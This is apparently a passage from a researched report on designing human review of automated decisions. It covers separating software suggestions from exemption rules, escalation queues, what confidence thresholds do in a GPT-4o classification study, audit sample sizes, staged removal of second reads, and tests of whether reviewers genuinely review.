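The laws on human review mostly leave organisations to decide which cases a person sees and how to check the others. The failures at hospitals, insurers and public agencies point to several design patterns that would have prevented some of the harm or exposed it sooner. Each takes up reviewers' time or makes somebody wait, so an organisation has to choose where to use them. To choose well, it needs to know how often its software and its reviewers are wrong.

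### Labels that cannot close a case

A single database field often holds the software's label and also determines, through the routing rule, whether anyone reviews the case. At ICE, the label "experienced officer" both described a recruit and assigned them to the short training course.

A safer design gives the software its own field for a proposed label. A separate rule then determines whether the case may skip review, using facts that the software cannot edit, such as the type of case or the amount of money involved. Kasneci and Kasneci call this separating suggestion from permission. The software can still put a wrong label on a record, but it can't exempt a kind of case that the organisation wants people to see. The organisation has to maintain a second set of rules and review every case that isn't exempt. At ICE, spending two minutes reviewing each of the 12,000 hires would have taken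 400 hours. Whoever controls the exemption rule should not also be responsible for speed, because the easiest way to shorten a queue is to exempt more cases from it.

The rule for human review should be strictest for outcomes that harm someone or are hard to undo. The VA's software can grant a death benefit but not deny one, whereas Michigan's could accuse people of fraud and start collecting money from them. The harmful outcome depends on the setting. When software classifies a photo of a mole, it is the reassuring label, because a cancer could be missed.

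Reviewers don't always give the harmful outcome the most attention. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment process in which a hiring manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, while the same process rejects another candidate with one click because of a low score. This may be because the manager will have to work with the successful candidate and will never meet the other.

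Requiring a person to review every adverse decision can be expensive when there are many of them. Cigna, for example, issued 300,000 denials in two months. If the sums are small, an organisation can decide in the affected person's favour without review, as Cigna did with cheap tests before it introduced PxDx.

A person's involvement doesn't guarantee a good decision. US rules call for civil servants to decide food assistance claims, yet *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of the denials in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice. Reviewers do better when they can get information that the software lacks. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, gives the example of an algorithm that treats an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a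 comma. Another algorithm might draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. A reviewer can sort out both cases, but only if they are allowed to look beyond the software's data and overrule it.

### Cases that the software cannot place

The record system in Spokane could have blocked the orders it could not deliver, as the VA's older system did. The alternative is to escalate, which means the system accepts the order, notifies the doctor that it has not arrived, and alerts a named member of staff. Blocking works well when the user is still at the screen and knows how to fix the problem. Escalation is better for urgent orders, because blocking might delay a test, and for overnight processing, when no user is there.

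The same principle applies to data that the software doesn't recognise. A rule to hold every result with an unfamiliar message would have caught the damaged blood samples that Mayo Clinic's software missed after a change of instruments. Engineers call this failing closed. The rule would also hold many good results after an upgrade, until somebody updated the list of messages.

Staff can test routing by sending deliberately faulty cases through the whole system and checking whether they reach a person. One test order with a mismatched location would probably have exposed the problem in Spokane before the launch.

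Blocked and escalated cases need a queue with a deadline and a named owner, who should have a deputy. The deadline should suit the most urgent case that could be in the queue. If that could be a follow-up appointment in four weeks, someone should check the queue every day or two, even though it will often be empty. No one had this job in the military hospitals that used the same software as Spokane. The owner should report the age of the oldest case as well as the number waiting.

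### Waiting for the reviewer

Missouri told its counties to suspend flagged voters first and confirmed afterwards whether they were citizens. Confirming citizenship before suspending anyone takes no more of the reviewers' time, since they check the same names either way. But while a case waits for review, any wrong payment continues and any noncitizen stays on the roll.

The Dutch tax office uses software to select people and businesses for closer checks. Under the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), selection may have significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention, unless a specific law allows otherwise. The office had more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s, and only a few involved machine learning. It reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of the tools and none for almost 15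 percent, and it did not know about the rest. The authority told the office to assess whether the reported intervention was meaningful. It also accepted that a tool without significant effects doesn't always need a reviewer.

The organisation also has to decide what happens if the reviewer never gets to a case. The fairest rule is often that an accusation lapses after, say, 30 days, and that a risky clearance does not take effect without review. But lapsed cases also skip review, and during a backlog they would include real fraud, so the organisation should count them and audit them along with the other unreviewed cases.

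### Changes that staff can undo

To reverse a change, staff need a log of the old label, the new one, the time and the version of the rule that made the change. Kasneci and Kasneci would also record the evidence the software used and how uncertain it was. If a rule turns out to be faulty, staff can use the log to find every record it changed and restore the old labels, without waiting for people to complain.

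The log should cover reviewers too. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's guidance on auditing AI, asks organisations to record when and why a reviewer overrides the software. It also asks for a way to reopen decisions, for instance if one reviewer has been getting them wrong.

Detailed logs take up storage and keep sensitive data for longer. Using them to restore a label also doesn't give people back what they lost in the meantime, such as the homes some people lost in Michigan.

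### What a score threshold does

Many systems give each output a confidence score and send every output that scores below a threshold to a person for review. The resulting workload can depend on technical details that the managers who approve the threshold never see.

Louise Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested this with GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The model sorted 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared its labels with those of human coders. She used eight configurations that an organisation might reasonably choose, including one that left out the worked examples and another that asked the model to reason step by step. Their accuracy was almost the same, between 68.2 and 70.3 percent, with no statistically significant differences.

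Yorke then applied one rule to all eight, which was to send every output with a score below 0.99 to review. Depending on the configuration, the rule selected between 0.9 and 41.0 percent of outputs. For 100,000 records, that would mean 900 reviews or 41,000. Scaled up in the same way, two of the configurations compare like this:

| Per 100,000 records | Default configuration | Step-by-step reasoning |
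|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 36,000 | 900 |
| Skipping review | 64,000 | 99,100 |
| Labels that differ from the human coding, among those skipping review | about 10,500 | about 31,000 |

In the default configuration, the threshold helped direct review to the less accurate labels. The labels that skipped review were 83.6 percent accurate, while those selected for review must have been only about 45 percent accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, nearly every score was close to 1, whether the label was right or wrong.

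This difference comes partly from how Yorke extracted the score. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The score was the highest probability of any valid topic code at one selected position in the output. When the model wrote its reasoning first, that position could come before the final answer, so the score might not have applied to the final label.

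The study has other limits. The review was hypothetical, so it can't show how many errors reviewers would have corrected. It covered one task and one model, and the scores were uncalibrated, so a score of 0.99 doesn't mean a 99 percent chance of being right. The human coding is also debatable in places, such as a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis that the coders filed under law and crime but three configurations classified as social welfare. The study is good evidence that the same threshold can produce very different workloads, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real agencies.

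An organisation could instead run several configurations and send a case to review whenever they disagree. In Yorke's data, this would have sent 24 percent of the questions to review. All eight configurations agreed on the other 908, but their label differed from the human coding on 191 of these (21 percent). The configurations all used the same model, so they often made the same mistake.

Official guidance does not settle these choices. Yorke examined 37 documents, 19 from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions. Both sets call for testing and human oversight of AI, and one UK framework recommends testing the triggers that hand a case to a person. But the documents don't consistently call for organisations to report how their set-up affects which cases reach a reviewer, and they mostly leave the measures and pass marks to the developer or the public body. In an example from the same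 UK framework, reviewers judge more than 80 percent of sampled outputs acceptable. An agency that used that figure for 80,000 cleared cases could tolerate almost 16,000 bad ones. Yorke did not study whether organisations comply with the documents.

It makes more sense to approve a threshold based on its measured results than on its numerical value. The organisation needs to know what share of cases the threshold sends to review and how many of the unreviewed decisions are wrong. It should measure both again after any change to the model, the prompt or the way it calculates the score.

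### How many cleared cases to check

If a share *p* of the cleared cases is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* checks find nothing wrong, the organisation can be 95 percent confident that *p*, the false omission rate, is below 3/*n*.

Take the agency whose software clears 80,000 cases. If 600 random checks find no errors, the rate could still be 0.5 percent, which means 400 wrong clearances. If 3,000 checks find none, the upper limit is 80. When the checks do find errors, the limit rises:

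| Cases checked | Wrong clearances found | Best estimate for all 80,000 | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 600 | 2 | about 270 | about 840 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 400 | about 620 |

At five minutes each, 600 checks take 50 hours and 3,000 take 250, compared with about 6,700 hours to read all 80,000.

These figures assume that the auditors always recognise a wrong clearance. If they recognise only three in four, 600 checks that find no errors are compatible with as many as about 530 errors, instead of 400. Better evidence helps auditors recognise errors, such as an in-person examination instead of a second look at a photograph. Hiding the software's label also helps, because auditors who know the case has already passed may be more inclined to pass it again.

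Spreading the checks over the year is better than doing them all at once. Suppose a software update makes 5 percent of clearances wrong. An agency that checks about 60 cases a week has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong clearance in the first week. If it checks only 12 a week, the chance is slightly below 50 percent.

The audit should also include some cases that reviewers have already closed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the US food assistance programme and compares a system in which people review only the cases that AI flags with one in which unflagged cases can also get an ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target under the first system and 25 under the second. With perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. The second system depended less on the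 AI, but it was more vulnerable to reviewers who failed to correct a flagged error, because flagged cases got no further review. The numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but any system that treats a reviewer's verdict as final would leave such errors uncorrected.

### Rare errors that do great harm

Random samples are poor at catching rare errors. If ten of the 80,000 cleared cases are disastrous errors, such as missed melanomas, a random audit of 3,000 has about a one in three chance of including any of them. The audit's estimate of a very low error rate might be correct even though the sample missed the errors that matter most.

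Targeted sampling directs some checks to cases where a mistake is more likely or would be especially harmful. These might be cases just above the threshold, cases that a new rule has cleared, or cases from patient groups that are scarce in the test data. If eight of the ten disasters are among 2,000 such cases, checking all 2,000 would take 167 hours and could find all eight. When the Australian laboratory investigated only its most suspicious blood samples, 12 of 110 contained the wrong patient's blood. At a rate of one in 1,000, a random sample of 110 would probably have contained none.

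A targeted sample works only if someone has guessed correctly where the errors are. It also overstates the overall error rate unless the organisation weights the results, as the VA's inspector general did with death benefits. So an organisation also needs a random sample, which measures the overall rate and can reveal mistakes nobody expected. It should keep the two sets of results separate.

### Removing a second reader in stages

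Hospitals can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop having people check every case the software clears. An NHS hospital that wants to drop the second read of moles could have dermatologists check every planned discharge at first, then half, then a tenth, and then a small random share permanently. Before each reduction, it would compare the misses with a preset limit. If later checks found more misses than the limit allowed, the hospital would return to checking the previous share.

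Each stage keeps specialists busy for longer. Confirming the limit also takes more checks than 3/*n* suggests, because that formula assumes the checks find no errors, and real software makes some. If the true rate is one cancer per 300 planned discharges, as in the four-site evaluation of DERM, a hospital would need roughly 5,000 checks to show that the rate is below 0.5 percent. That is about twice as many patients as DERM discharged at the two sites in the Vienna study. Hospitals could pool their results if they use the same software version and settings.

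### How to tell whether reviewers are reviewing

An organisation can check whether review is only nominal by timing the reviewers, comparing how often they overrule the software with how often it is wrong, or planting test cases. Each method can mislead when used alone.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. A very short time, such as the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna, can be strong evidence of nominal review. But a simple case may need little time, and a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide a batch of instant approvals. A long time is weak evidence of careful review, because the file may have been open over lunch, and reviewers who know they are being timed can wait before they click. The physicians in Pakistan were not rushed and still followed wrong advice. Logging which documents the reviewer opened also helps, although a reviewer can open a document without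 reading it.

The override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the software's answer. The UK regulator wanted organisations to identify reviewers who routinely agree with the software and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The rate means little until the organisation compares it with the software's error rate. If 8 percent of the software's answers are wrong and a reviewer overrides 1 percent, the reviewer has missed at least seven-eighths of the errors. If only 1 percent are wrong, the same reviewer may be catching every error.

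The error rate used to judge reviewers has to come from the same kind of case they review. In Yorke's default configuration, about 30 percent of all labels differed from the human coding, but about 55 percent of those below the threshold did. A manager who expected reviewers to override 30 percent of the below-threshold labels would be satisfied with someone who missed almost half of the errors.

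A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are doing a good job. In the blood-tube experiment, staff overruled the model about 74 times, but only eight of those decisions corrected a mistake.

Planted test cases avoid this problem because the organisation knows the right answer. It adds cases that the software got wrong to the normal queue and counts how many the reviewers correct. The ICO suggests something similar, which it calls "mystery shopping". The test also needs cases that the software got right, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The organisation can then measure how often reviewers correct wrong answers and how often they change right answers to wrong ones. Combined with the software's error rate from the audit, these figures show whether the reviewers reduce errors overall.

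The results depend on which errors the organisation plants. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but a test made up only of altered figures would have overstated how well these systems find errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

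Planted cases can also be too easy to recognise, for instance if they all have invented names. If there are too many, reviewers will be more alert than they are in normal work. If there are too few, the results will be imprecise. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 66 to 90 percent. The organisation must remove every planted case before it takes effect, or a real person could lose a payment because of a test.

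### How much reviewing an organisation can afford

All of these checks draw on the same staff. For the agency with 100,000 flagged records, a year's work at five minutes a case might look like this:

| Task | Cases | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that the software sends to review | 20,000 | 1,667 |
| Random audit | 3,000 | 250 |
| Targeted audit | 2,000 | 167 |
| Planted test cases | 500 | 42 |
| Total | 25,500 | about 2,130 |

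This takes a little over one full-time person, while reading all 100,000 records would take five. The audits and tests account for about a fifth of the hours.

The plan fails if the workload grows faster than the staff. During the pandemic, US unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims. Ho and colleagues describe one state that estimated it would need at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 percent. If cases triple and staff grow by 42 percent, reviewers who had five minutes per case will have less than two and a half. Review can become nominal this way without anyone deciding that it should. A new prompt would have about the same effect if it raised the share of cases sent to review from 20 to 41 percent, which is well within the range Yorke found.

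Kasneci and Kasneci propose minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions. If each case must get at least five minutes, extra cases lengthen the queue instead of leading reviewers to approve faster. Managers then have to hire people, let the least harmful cases through or accept the delay. It is better to decide the order of these choices before a crisis. The ICO also suggests falling back to manual processing if the software fails, but an organisation that automated to save on staff may no longer have enough people who can do the work.

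Ho and colleagues argue that US agencies are probably breaking the law if they adopt AI for benefits without evaluating it, because due process depends partly on the risk of a wrong decision. On this view, spending time on audits and tests is a necessary part of using the software. That time is the easiest to cut when a backlog builds up, because no patient or claimant is waiting for an audit result. One remedy is to put the audit cases in the ordinary queue, unmarked and with the same deadline as the rest.
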